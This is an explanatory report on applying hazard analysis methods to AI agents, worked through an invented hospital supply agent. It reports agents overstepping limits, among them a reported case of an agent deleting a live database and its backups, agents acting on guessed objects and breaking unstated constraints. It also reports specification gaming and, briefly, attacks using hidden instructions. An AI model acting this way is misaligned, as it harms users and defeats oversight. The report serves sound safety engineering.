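# Hazard Analysis for AI Agents with Vague Goals and Long Plans

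## What hazard analysis does, and why AI agents are hard to analyse

Hazard analysis is a branch of safety engineering used to find out how a system could cause harm before it does, and to decide which hazards to address first. Engineers developed it for weapons, aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to apply it to AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, reading each result before taking the next action.

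An analysis begins with a description of the system: its parts, its purpose, its surroundings, and the outcomes that the people concerned are not willing to accept. A team works through this description systematically and writes down how each of those outcomes could come about. The team then produces a list of dangerous situations and their causes, an order of priority, and a set of requirements or design changes. It can do this before an accident has happened and before the system is finished, and it does better to start early. According to the foreword to the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), such studies had done so little to improve designs mainly because they were done too late and in isolation from the design work.

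### Where the methods come from

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts start with each possible failure and work forward to its effects. According to IEEE's *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, the US military developed the method in the 1940s and documented it in 1949, and it later spread to commercial aerospace, car making and semiconductors. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, notes that some writers credit Ford with creating it in 1977, although Ford and Toyota were already using it before then.

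In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team meets several times to apply guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" to each step of a process and consider what each deviation would do. The method comes from the British chemical company ICI, where a production manager, Ken Gee, spent three days a week for four months examining the design of a phenol plant, according to the article *Trevor Kletz* in The Chemical Engineer. *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* (Crawley, 2018) dates the method's beginnings to 1964 and the first trial of its full form to 1968.

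Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Analysts use it to look for instructions and actions that are unsafe in some context even when nothing has broken. STPA is based on an accident model called STAMP, which Leveson first set out in a 2004 paper, according to *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014). The idea behind the model is that in complex systems that depend on software, most accidents start with unsafe interactions and inadequate control, and few start with a broken component (*Who Analyses the Analyser?*, 2026).

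### The vocabulary

A loss is an outcome that the people with a stake in the system are not willing to accept, and they decide which outcomes count. Examples in the STPA handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) include deaths and injuries, property damage, pollution, leaks of sensitive information, a failed mission and a ruined reputation.

A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss if the surroundings are unfavourable. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear power plant, where the hazard is the release of radioactive material. Whether anyone dies also depends on the wind direction and the distance to the nearest town. The plant's engineers control the release but not these conditions, so the analysis concentrates on the release. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) points out that traditional methods define a hazard more narrowly, as a potential source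 of harm that typically arises from a component failure. The wider definition does not restrict the cause, so a system can be in a hazardous state while all its parts work.

A failure mode is a particular way in which a part or function does not do what it should. A valve can stick open, stick shut or leak, and each of these has its own effects. FMEA analysts judge every failure mode on three scales, usually from 1 to 10:

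- Severity is how bad the effect is. The Department of Defense instructs analysts to consider the worst potential consequence, measured by injury or damage.
- Likelihood is how often they expect the cause or the failure to occur.
- Detectability is how hard the failure is to catch before it does harm. The scale runs against everyday usage, since a high number means hard to catch.

Analysts multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number, which they use to rank the rows of the FMEA worksheet. A safeguard is any measure that prevents a failure, catches it or limits its effect.

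### How an agent works

A person gives the agent an instruction. The language model receives it with a description of the available tools, and produces a plan or at least a next step. Ordinary software around the model turns that step into a tool call, such as a database query, a purchase order or an email, and adds the result to the record of the task as text. The model then processes the longer record and produces the next step. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as complete or the run reaches a limit.

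*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) describes a test built around this cycle. For each action, the agent names an object, an operation and its parameters, and gives a reason. The simulated environment then reports whether the action succeeded and what changed. By default, a run stops after 50 steps if the agent has not already ended it.

The cycle makes it hard to predict what an agent will do. An analyst can in principle go through every state of a conventional automated controller and the action that belongs to it. Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* why this does not work for agents built on generative models. Such an agent has a partial view of its world, and its actions change that world in ways nobody can fully foresee, so any plan made at the start must be checked and revised along the way. The models are also sensitive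 to context, so a small change in the input can produce a large change in the response.

This report uses an invented example throughout. A hospital gives a supply agent the instruction "keep the ward stocked and cut waste". The agent can read stock levels, place orders, cancel standing orders and email suppliers. It takes about 300 actions in 30 days. One storeroom is not connected to the stock data, and product recalls reach the staff on paper. In a typical cycle, the agent reads the stock level for surgical gloves, compares it with recent use, places an order, reads the supplier's delivery date and moves on to the next item.

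### Gaps, missing facts and long runs

The hospital's instruction is an underspecified objective, meaning that it leaves open choices that the safety of the outcome depends on. It does not specify how many days of supply count as "stocked", or whether "waste" means expired goods, money or shelf space. It also does not rank the two aims for cases where they conflict, such as an expensive drug that the ward rarely uses but cannot do without.

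Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, measured how such gaps affect an agent's work. They removed information about the goal, the constraints, the inputs or the context from complete tasks in three existing test collections. On one collection, which tests the use of software tools, five models from late 2025 had solved between 87 and 100 per cent of the complete tasks in at least one of three attempts. On 100 incomplete versions, the figure fell to between 39 and 47 per cent. It rose again by 21 to 32 percentage points when the agents could put questions to a simulated user. In earlier trials, agents had failed every time on half of the 100 versions, so the drop shows how much a gap can matter, but not how often real instructions contain one. Deleting a detail completely could make the gap easier to notice than leaving vague wording in its place. When a task referred only to "the file",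 which is vague in the same way as "cut waste", agents often made a confident and wrong assumption.

In these cases the agent failed to finish a task, which is more often a nuisance than a danger. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter studied failures that come closer to harm. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space. No sensible person making that request would mean to include active projects or files without a backup. They tested 16 models on 205 scenarios with unstated requirements of this kind, and the best model met every requirement in 48.3 per cent of them. They had kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, so the figure describes hard cases, and we can infer little from it about everyday requests.

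A more careful instruction would not help with the paper recalls, because the agent has a missing input, which is information, a limit or a permission that it lacks and needs to choose safely. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes agents taking actions that are valid in form, sanctioned by the user and sensible in context, but that break the organisation's rules. When the agent acted, it could not see the facts that would have revealed the violation. In the paper's test, every tool returns clean business data with nothing in it to signal the rule. Similarly, the hospital agent sees no sign of a recall when it reorders a product that the manufacturer has recalled. The catalogue lists the item, the stock level is low and the supplier accepts the order.

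An agent can sometimes find missing information by looking around, for instance by listing the contents of a folder. It can't check the unconnected storeroom this way because none of its tools can access it. The stock data also look complete, with no blank where the storeroom should be.

The remaining difficulty is the planning horizon, meaning the number of actions the agent takes, or the length of time it works, before a person resets or confirms the task. Pu and colleagues describe long-horizon work as dozens to hundreds of actions in sequence, where a person is available but consulting them has drawbacks. Each question interrupts somebody and holds up the work, and asking too often wears down the user's trust. If a ward manager checks the hospital agent's work once a week, the agent takes about 70 actions between checks. A cancelled order from Monday then affects Tuesday's stock levels,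 which affect Wednesday's orders. Long runs can also overload the agent with information, and Bellay and colleagues note that an overloaded agent can lose earlier instructions, including safety instructions.

How often agents stop to ask about a risky choice depends heavily on the model and the setting. In Pu and colleagues' software-repair tasks, GPT-5.2 asked the simulated user at least one question in 81 per cent of trials, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked any. The researchers also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of the user. Over the same 300 trials, it asked 266 questions of a supervisor who was sitting by to help, and 124 of a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. The questions raised its average score by 25.6 points with the supervisor and by 16.7 with the executive, whom ward staff resemble more closely.

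People may also check less as agents get better. In February 2026 Anthropic reported on how its own staff used its programming agent, Claude Code. From August to December the agent's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These are a company's figures for its own product. They also come from programming, where people can test the work before they rely on it, which staff on a ward can't do.

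### Harm without a failure

Suppose nurses start taking catheters from the unconnected storeroom because it is nearer. The stock data cover only the connected shelves, so recorded use falls. The agent reads the lower figures, treats the standing order as surplus and cancels it, in keeping with its goal to "cut waste". The shelves look full for some weeks. Then the storeroom runs empty, the nurses go back to the connected shelves, and the ward uses up catheters faster than the supplier can deliver more.

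No part of this system broke. The stock data were accurate for the shelves they covered, the cancellation went through as intended, and the agent followed its instruction using a permission the hospital had given it. Yet the ward was in a hazardous state from the moment the order lapsed, and one busy night would be enough to cause a loss.

The older methods have trouble with this case because they assume that the system has a stated function and that some part departs from it. The Department of Defense requires the contractor to define failure in advance, as performance parameters and allowable limits for each specified output, and its standard excludes software. HAZOP is more flexible, since a deviation need not be a breakdown, but a team can apply the guide word "less" to an order only if it has an intended quantity to compare the order with, and nobody at the hospital has written one down.

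The problem is older than AI. Leveson and Thomas describe accidents in which every component met its requirements. The Mars Polar Lander had sensitive sensors on its legs to detect touchdown. Engineers expected the sensors to give false signals as the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention this. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. In Washington state, rental cars with an anti-theft device brought a ferry service to a standstill. The device disabled any car that moved with its engine off, which included cars parked on a moving ferry.

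Agents also fail in the ordinary sense. *HINTBench* (2026) catalogues agents that overstep what the user authorised, for example by cancelling tomorrow's hotel booking along with tonight's restaurant reservation. FMEA can handle this because the agent exceeds a limit set by the instruction. The catheter order is harder to analyse because the hospital set no such limit.

The hospital could set the limit itself. If the analysts write down that the ward must always hold a week's supply of catheters, the cancelled order becomes a departure from a stated function, and the older methods can deal with it. Engineers have already adapted both methods to software, and Teikari lists a HAZOP guide phrase, "function uses incorrect inputs", that could well lead a team to check the storeroom. But Teikari adds that the failure modes of software components are generally unknown and that it takes experienced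 experts to find them. For an agent, the experts must also supply the limits that the instruction left out, and an FMEA worksheet has no column that prompts for them. STPA avoids part of the problem by starting from losses, though somebody must still name them. A control action that could lead to a named loss, such as cancelling an order at the wrong moment, then counts as unsafe even if it breaks no rule.

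## Setting the scope: losses, unstated goals and missing inputs

An analyst studying the hospital's supply agent starts with a one-sentence instruction and a list of four tools. Before any of the three methods can be applied, someone has to decide what counts as harm, how much of the hospital to include in the system, and what is missing from the instruction.

### Who is affected, and what they could lose

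Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapted the opening steps of STPA to agents in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*. They list the people who use the system and those it affects indirectly, identify what each values, and turn each value into a loss. Their example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes by moving meetings and emailing the people invited. Leaking private information is a loss because the user values privacy, and a late message is a loss because the other attendees value prompt notice. The case they describe involves no attacker and no tool failure. The user books a medical appointment, the agent moves a work meeting to make room for it, and the email to colleagues discloses what the appointment is for.

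At the hospital, the ward manager and the nurses use the system directly. Patients never see it but have the most to lose. The finance office, the suppliers and the neighbouring wards that share their deliveries are also affected. Going through what each of these values gives four losses:

- L1: a patient comes to harm because the ward has run out of an item.
- L2: a patient comes to harm from a recalled or expired product.
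- L3: the hospital spends money on goods it never uses.
- L4: confidential information reaches a supplier by email.

The list is deliberately short because every later step refers back to it. Doshi and colleagues then decide which losses are important enough to justify a requirement. The ward manager might accept some of L3 to avoid L1. The analyst should write down this trade-off because the agent's instruction covers only the money.

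A published checklist can help a team that has run out of ideas. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) sorts agent risks by the part or ability they come from, such as making business transactions or sending official communications, both of which the supply agent does. The paper uses "hazard" for the resulting impact, which this report would call a loss. It also suggests that organisations keep only the risks that academic research or industry cases support. That keeps a general register manageable, but it would exclude the unconnected storeroom, which no research or industry case describes.

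### Where the system ends

The boundary separates what the hospital can change from what it can't. The agent, its tools, the stock database and the ordering software are clearly inside. The nurses who take items from the shelves are also inside, because their habits determine what the database records. The supplier's warehouse is outside, and a late delivery is one of the outside conditions that can turn a hazard into a loss.

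The storeroom is the difficult case, but it belongs inside the boundary because the hospital owns it and could readily connect it. A team that draws the boundary around everything the agent can access will leave the storeroom out, and the analysis will miss the same information the agent lacks. Teikari gives a starker example of the same mistake from nuclear power. An analyst could assume, "rather unwisely", that a plant always has external power, and then never examine what happens when both the grid and the emergency supply fail.

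### What the instruction leaves open

With the losses and the boundary in place, the analyst can go through the instruction and write down the choices it leaves to the agent. Five questions cover most of them. The answers below are ones the ward manager might give:

- Which outcomes count? "Stocked" means seven days' supply of every item on the ward's list, and "waste" means goods that expire on the shelf.
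- What may the agent trade for what? It may let goods expire to avoid a shortage, but never the other way round.
- What must it leave alone? It must not touch standing orders for resuscitation equipment, or any other ward's orders.
- When should it stop? It should stop cutting an item's orders once a month has passed with nothing expired.
- When should it ask? It should ask before it cancels any standing order.

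*Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey by Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), similarly divides an agent's task into goals, constraints and budgets (limits on things like money and time). The hospital's original instruction contains two goals but no constraints or budgets.

If 12 of the agent's 300 actions in a month are cancellations, the rule about asking will interrupt the ward manager about three times a week, which is probably bearable. Having to approve every order would not be. The answers also depend on who gives them, and the finance office might well have ranked shortage and waste differently. An analyst can't settle that disagreement, but can make sure it happens before the agent starts work.

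### How a gap becomes a hazard

An agent with an incomplete instruction still has to produce a next step, so it fills the gap, usually with a common default or a quantity it can measure. From then on, the choice looks like any other part of the plan.

In an invented example of one such choice, the connected shelves hold 90 catheters and the ward uses 12 a day, which gives 90 ÷ 12 = 7.5 days of cover. The standing order is essential if "stocked" means seven days of cover, but it looks like waste if the agent settles on three, because the same shelves then look overfull. The instruction gives no reason to prefer either figure.

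Three kinds of gap are easy to confuse, and each needs a different repair. A formal distinction in *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) helps to separate them. In the paper's account, a solver first turns the words of a problem into variables and equations, then works out the unknown. Suppose Janet had some eggs, ate one, and wants to know how many are left. The equation is y = x₀ − x₁ with x₁ = 1, but the problem doesn't give x₀, so y has no answer. *QuestBench* calls this underspecification. It reserves "semantic ambiguity" for trouble at the first stage, where the words allow several different sets of equations, each of which may be solvable.

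The goal "cut waste" is ambiguous in this sense because it has several possible meanings. An agent could pursue any of them competently, so the fix is to choose one.

A wrong stand-in is harder to spot because the problem appears to be solved. The agent needs to know which catheters the ward doesn't need. It has no measure of need, so it relies on recorded use instead. This works until the nurses start using the other storeroom and recorded use drops to 2 a day. The shelves then seem to hold 90 ÷ 2 = 45 days of supply, which appears to justify cancelling the standing order. The arithmetic is correct, but recorded use no longer reflects what the ward needs. The fix is to add a second measure that the first cannot distort, such as a weekly count by hand.

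Researchers call the extreme form of this "specification gaming", in which a system scores well on the stated measure in a way that defeats the measure's purpose. In an experiment that Clark and Amodei described at OpenAI in 2016, a program learned to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The boat circled, hitting the same few targets and crashing into other boats. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players. Qi and colleagues link such behaviour to training methods that reward a misspecified objective. The supply agent can have a similar problem without any special training. If the hospital judges it by the monthly value of expired goods, every cancelled order improves the figure, including the ones that leave the ward short. The manager sees the same figure improve and may think all is well, so the error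 can continue until someone needs a catheter and there isn't one.

An agent with the right goal and a sound measure may also cross a limit that nobody stated. The hospital can fix this by stating the limit, but the wording matters. A rule to keep "seven days' supply" fails here if the agent calculates days from recorded use, because the stock then appears to be enough for 45 days. A rule to keep at least 84 catheters, which is seven days' supply at the true rate of use, would reveal the problem on the fourth day after the last delivery, when the count falls from 84 to 82.

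### Six kinds of missing input

The gaps so far concern what the hospital wants, but an agent can also lack facts about the ward or permission to act on them. A hazard analyst needs finer categories than the four Pu and colleagues used, because the right response to a gap depends on who could fill it. The table lists six kinds of gap and what happens when the agent asks, stops or guesses.

| Missing input | At the hospital | The agent asks | The agent stops | The agent guesses |
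|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | What "waste" means | The manager chooses a meaning | Waste continues | It cuts whatever is easiest to measure |
| Parameter | Days of supply to hold | The manager gives a number | Nobody orders and the shelves empty | It picks a typical figure |
| Current state | Stock in the unconnected storeroom | A nurse counts it | The standing order continues | It takes recorded use for total use |
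| Feedback | Whether a delivery arrived complete | A nurse checks the boxes | Reordering waits | It counts the full order as received |
| Permission | Whether it may cancel a critical order | The manager approves or refuses | The standing order continues | It cancels because the tool allows it |
| Stop condition | When waste is low enough | The manager sets a floor | It ends the cuts early | It cuts a little more every week |

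Missing feedback will return as a cause of unsafe actions in STPA.

Stopping is usually the cautious choice for an agent that deletes files, but patients depend on the supply agent to act. If it stops ordering gloves until somebody tells it how many days of stock to hold, it creates the shortage described in L1. Stopping is safe only where the system stays safe in the state the agent leaves it, as with a standing order that continues without the agent. For the other rows, the analyst has to specify a fallback, such as repeating last month's order until someone answers.

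Asking and stopping also depend on the agent having some sign that information is missing. Anyone who reads the instruction closely can see that it omits the number of days. But nothing in the agent's data hints at the storeroom or the paper recalls, so the agent would "guess" about them just by taking the ordinary next step, and a more cautious model would do the same.

### How often agents ask

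The table treats the three responses as equally available. In experiments they are far from equally common.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started with 500 reports of software faults, each detailed enough for a programmer to work from. A language model shortened every report, removing details such as error messages, and agents received a random mixture of full and shortened versions. The agents could question a simulated user who had the full report. When told only that they could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask on 44 per cent of the shortened reports and Claude Haiku 3.5 on 97 per cent.

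Stronger encouragement had very different effects from one model to the next:

| Model, strongly encouraged to ask | Failed to ask when details were missing | Asked when nothing was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 66% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% |

Llama's figure in the first column is low simply because it asked about nearly everything. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any wording, although it was one of the stronger models at programming in the test. The instruction "Ask if you are unsure" is therefore a weak safeguard until somebody has tested it on the model in use. The researchers counted only questions in the first three turns, so they would have missed any asked later.

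In a separate trial they required the models to ask questions, and every model then solved more of the shortened reports, with relative gains of up to 74 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of its success rate on the full reports. The Sonnet models tended to search the code first and ask only about what they couldn't find there, which would also suit a busy ward. The simulated user always answered, but the researchers note that real users may be less cooperative.

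An agent must notice that information is missing and also pick the right question to ask. Li and colleagues tested only the second skill, using problems that lacked exactly one fact and a list of questions to choose from. Leading models chose correctly more than 80 per cent of the time in school mathematics, but only 40 to 50 per cent of the time in logic and planning. They often failed on problems whose complete versions they could solve. In the planning problems they rarely chose "not sure", even when it was on the list. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and puzzles about stacking blocks are very different from work in a hospital, but the results suggest that a model can be good at a task without being good at spotting what information is missing from it.

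More recent models ask questions more readily, but not on every kind of task. In Pu and colleagues' trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked a question in 73 per cent of runs on tasks with business tools and in 11 per cent of runs on software repair, so we can't reliably predict how often a model will ask on one kind of work from how often it asks on another.

Unlike these studies, *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked closely at damage. It used tasks from day-to-day software operations, such as deleting old code branches or rolling back a release. It mentions a reported case from 2026 in which an agent working for the company PocketOS was meant to stay within a test environment. The agent's instruction did not enforce that limit, and the agent deleted the company's live database and the backups.

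The researchers built 69 tasks and wrote 32 versions of each instruction. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the object, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to shared systems. Five combinations of model and software ran every version without a human approving individual steps. Depending on the combination, the agent acted on the wrong object or went further than necessary in 27 to 46 per cent of all runs. The paper's headline range of 55.8 to 67.8 per cent covers only the runs in which the agent acted.

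Vagueness about the object lowered performance the most. Among runs where the agent acted, the share in which it did the right thing and nothing more fell from 67.9 per cent when the instruction named a unique object to 8.6 per cent when the reference was vaguest. In the logs, agents inferred a plausible object from their surroundings and acted on it.

Agents acted about as often when a mistake would spread (64.0 per cent of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5 per cent). They asked more often as the object became vaguer. Ji and colleagues explain that when "the old one" could refer to several things, the agent has an obvious question to ask, while a danger signal points to no particular missing fact. If this carries over to the hospital, the agent might well ask which of two catheter sizes the ward wants, but cancel the order for either without asking.

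When the agents did not act, they rarely refused. They asked the user a question in between 1.7 and 44.5 per cent of all runs, and in others they stopped after a plan or a trial run without asking a clear question. The surrounding software affected the rate as well as the model. The same small OpenAI model asked in 31.8 per cent of runs inside OpenAI's own programming tool and in 10.5 per cent inside another. Most of the models were small, so the exact rates may not hold for today's strongest models. The indifference to danger appeared in all five combinations of model and software, which makes it harder to attribute to one weak model.

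The newest and largest of these experiments directly compares kinds of gap. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote six incomplete versions of each of 48 computer tasks, with the goal, context or constraints either ambiguous or missing. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, ran the tasks with four sets of surrounding software, for a total of 20,160 runs. The researchers separately scored whether the agent finished the intended task and whether it kept to the intended limits.

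| Version of the task | Finished the task | Kept to the limits | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

A missing goal mostly leads to unfinished work, which people notice. When constraints were missing, the agents finished as often as before, but every finished task broke a limit. The figure of 4.7 per cent needs careful interpretation because the researchers scored the agents against rules nobody had told them, in tasks that made restricted tools available. It is weak evidence of how willing the agents were to follow rules, since they followed the rules they were given almost perfectly. But it does show that managers can't detect a missing limit from the completion rate, which most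 of them would check first.

This seems to conflict with Pu and colleagues, who found that removing constraints cut success on tool-use tasks to between 31 and 37 per cent. The two groups use "constraint" differently. Pu and colleagues mean a detail the agent needs to get the right answer, such as what makes a customer a "top" customer. Huang and colleagues mean permissions and things the agent must preserve, and without these the agent reaches the right answer by a forbidden route. The table of missing inputs therefore lists parameters and permissions separately.

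Huang and colleagues did not answer the agents' questions. They estimated the value of an answer by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the average result for the complete version of the same task. They estimated that answers would have raised the rate of doing both by 24.1 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3.2 points when the constraints were missing. These gains suggest that agents asked questions in roughly 30 per cent of the runs without a goal and about 4 or 5 per cent of those without constraints. In the table, a missing goal is more harmful than an ambiguous one, but answers would reverse that order, with estimated rates of 36.6 per cent for a missing goal and 31.6 per cent for an ambiguous one, because agents ask more often when the goal is missing than when it is vague.

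Training may improve how agents ask for missing information more than prompting does. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports that prompts alone led models either to ask about every query or to ask questions too vague to recover the missing fact. A small model trained with separate rewards for knowing when to ask and for asking something useful beat stronger competitors. The tests used question answering, where a mistake produces a wrong answer rather than a harmful action such as cancelling an order.

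The sensible working assumption is that the supply agent will not ask about a limit it has never been given. The experiments ran for minutes or for a limited number of steps, with the gap present from the start, so they did not test what happens when a gap opens in the third week, as it does when the nurses change storerooms.

### Guide words for the agent's inputs

If the agent is unlikely to raise the question, the analysts have to, and HAZOP gives them a routine for doing so. As Teikari describes it, the team first defines the system and its intended functions, then the kinds of problem it is looking for. It divides the system into sections and pairs each guide word with a parameter, so that "more" and "flow" give "increased flow". For each deviation, the team works out the consequences and, if these could include an accident, the causes and existing safeguards. The results inform the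 decision on whether the system is acceptable as it stands.

An agent's actions differ from run to run, so it makes sense to apply the guide words to its inputs. The table does this for the catheter stock level and product recalls.

| Guide word | Stock level for catheters | Recall notice |
|---|---|---|
| No | The database returns nothing | No notice reaches the agent |
| More | The count includes expired packs | The notice covers batches that are safe |
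| Less | Nobody has scanned the latest delivery | The notice omits some affected batches |
| Part of | The count covers only the connected shelves | The notice names the product but no batch |
| As well as | The count includes packs reserved for another ward | The notice comes with an offer of an unapproved substitute |
| Reverse | Staff scan a return as a delivery | The agent reads the end of a recall as a new one |
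| Other than | The figure belongs to another catheter size | The notice concerns a similar product |
| Late | The figure dates from before the weekend | The notice arrives after the agent has reordered |

The "part of" entry, about the storeroom, and the "no" entry, about the paper recalls, already describe the hospital as it is. The other fourteen are conjectures that a nurse or a stock clerk could confirm or dismiss in a minute, which is a good reason to include one in the analysis.

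Engineers have also written longer prompts for software. Teikari reports that a Korean team studying the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor asked 20 questions about each of 19 software modules. One question was what would happen if a sensor value were "within range, but wrong". The supply agent's stock figure fits that description after the nurses change storerooms. A blank or an impossible number might make the agent stop, but 2 catheters a day is believable.

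The Korean engineers could recognise a deviation because the reactor software had a defined purpose, which was to send a shutdown signal when a measured value crosses a set point. HAZOP needs a stated design intent like this, but the hospital's instruction to "cut waste" doesn't specify quantities or when to stop. One of Teikari's software prompts is to check whether a function continues after its termination conditions are met. The hospital's instruction has no termination condition, so an agent that trimmed orders every week until the shelves were bare would not be deviating from any stated intent.

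Another problem is that HAZOP teams work from a diagram, and a missing input doesn't appear on it. The recall column exists only because somebody thought of recalls before the meeting. To help find missing inputs, a team can go through the six kinds for each decision and check whether the agent has each one, even if it isn't on the diagram.

The ward manager's answers to the five questions can serve as the missing design intent, so that the guide word "less" means fewer than 84 catheters. The study will still leave out anything the manager forgot, and applying the guide words will not reveal that the intent itself was wrong.

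### Insufficient specifications in ISO 21448

Car engineers have faced a related problem with driver assistance. An emergency braking system can brake hard on a clear road because its software mistakes a metal sign for an obstacle, even though every component works as designed. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, doesn't cover this because it deals with faults. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles: Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), was written to cover such cases.

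The standard recognises two kinds of weakness in a function that has no fault. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a camera's poor performance in low sun. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour under a triggering condition, which is a particular circumstance in the surroundings.

The catheter case fits this scheme well. The insufficiency is the lack of a minimum stock, the triggering condition is the nurses' move to the other storeroom, and the hazardous behaviour is the cancelled order. HAZOP was hard to apply because nothing had departed from the specification, but under ISO 21448 the specification itself can be the defect. Separating the insufficiency from its trigger also explains why an unchanged instruction can work for months and then fail.

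The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers reduce the known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or restricting its use, and search for unknown ones through analysis and testing under varied conditions. At the hospital, the analysts could run the agent on a simulated ward and change one circumstance at a time, such as having nurses switch storerooms, a supplier discontinue a product, or two deliveries arrive on the same day. After each run, they would check the state of the shelves against the four losses, whether or not the agent had followed its instruction. Ji and colleagues varied the instruction but kept the surroundings fixed, so the standard's approach would add tests of how changes in the surroundings affect the outcome.

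The method transfers less well than the vocabulary. A carmaker specifies one function and the roads on which it may operate, and can then apply years of testing to many thousands of identical vehicles. But a ward manager can rewrite the agent's instruction in ten seconds, after which some of the earlier test results may no longer apply. The hospital could reduce this problem by treating the instruction as part of the design and repeating the tests that depend on it whenever it changes.

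## Failure mode and effects analysis of an agent, step by step

An FMEA is a worksheet with one row for each way something can go wrong. Working from left to right, the team records the function of a part of the system, how that part could fail, the failure's effects and possible causes, and the existing safeguards. The team then adds the three ratings, an action to reduce the risk, and new ratings once someone has carried out the action.

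Barsalou (2022) advises drawing the team from several departments in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*. For the supply agent, the team needs at least a nurse, a pharmacist, a stock clerk and whoever maintains the agent's software. CSIRO's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, a guide for AI developers from Australia's national science agency, warns that the team's expertise limits the quality of the analysis. For example, only the nurse is likely to know that hospital staff sometimes take catheters from the unconnected storeroom.

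The team analyses the agent as the hospital first planned it, but judges its actions by the ward manager's later answers. Nobody has built those answers into the agent yet.

### Choosing the functions

Car makers keep separate worksheets for the design of a product and for the process that makes it. The process worksheet suits an agent better, because nobody can list the parts of a language model and write down what each one is for, but the agent's working cycle can be divided into five steps: interpret the task, plan, call a tool, read the result, and report.

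Each function needs a description specific enough for someone to tell whether the agent performed it. "Place one order that restores seven days' supply" is better than "Place orders" because the ways it can fail follow almost directly from the wording. *FMEA* (1997), a quick reference guide for engineers, treats a failure mode as an "anti function" and lists four forms: full, partial, intermittent and excess. For the order, these would be no order, too small an order, an order in some weeks but not others, and two orders instead of one.

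The team also has to decide whether to record each problem as a cause, a failure mode or an effect. As Barsalou notes, the same event can be any of the three, depending on where in the chain of events one looks. Misreading the stock level is a failure of "read the result", but it is also the cause of a bad cancellation under "call a tool". If both go into the worksheet as separate failures, the team counts one problem twice. The car industry's 2019 handbook places the effect in the process as a whole, the failure mode in one step, and the cause in something within that step. For the supply agent, the effect is what happens on the ward, the failure mode belongs to one of the five functions, and the cause lies in the model, its input or a tool.

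Khoo and colleagues offer three general prompts for finding causes: the agent itself performs badly, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions. Going through all three for each function takes a few minutes. The team can skip combinations that make no sense.

### Where to find failure modes

A team that has never watched an agent fail can borrow failure modes from three lists published by people who have, though they compiled the lists for different purposes.

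Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, produced the white paper *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* in April 2025. Microsoft drew on its own tests to list the failures, then refined the list with other teams in the company and outside developers. The paper separates security failures, in which a system loses confidentiality, availability or integrity, from safety failures, which often harm users or society. It also separates failures unique to agents from older ones, such as hallucination, that become more important when a model can act.

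The list emphasises attacks, and the revision does so even more. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven categories after a year of testing, including malicious plug-ins and images with hidden instructions. Few of these describe an agent causing harm when everyone is acting in good faith. "Session context contamination" could, although its definition involves an attacker who plants information early in a session that biases later steps without making any single step look wrong. The unconnected storeroom has much the same effect without an attacker. Microsoft's advice on using the list fits a worksheet well: for each category, consider whether it can occur in the system, under what conditions, and whether any control would detect or prevent it.

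The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST; Cemri et al., 2025) covers ordinary failures of agents that work in teams. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it sorts 1,642 recorded runs from seven software frameworks into 14 failure modes. These modes fall into three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the finished task. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applied the taxonomy to its own agents, lists modes such as repeating a step without progress, failing to ask for clarification, stopping too early and wrongly approving a faulty result.

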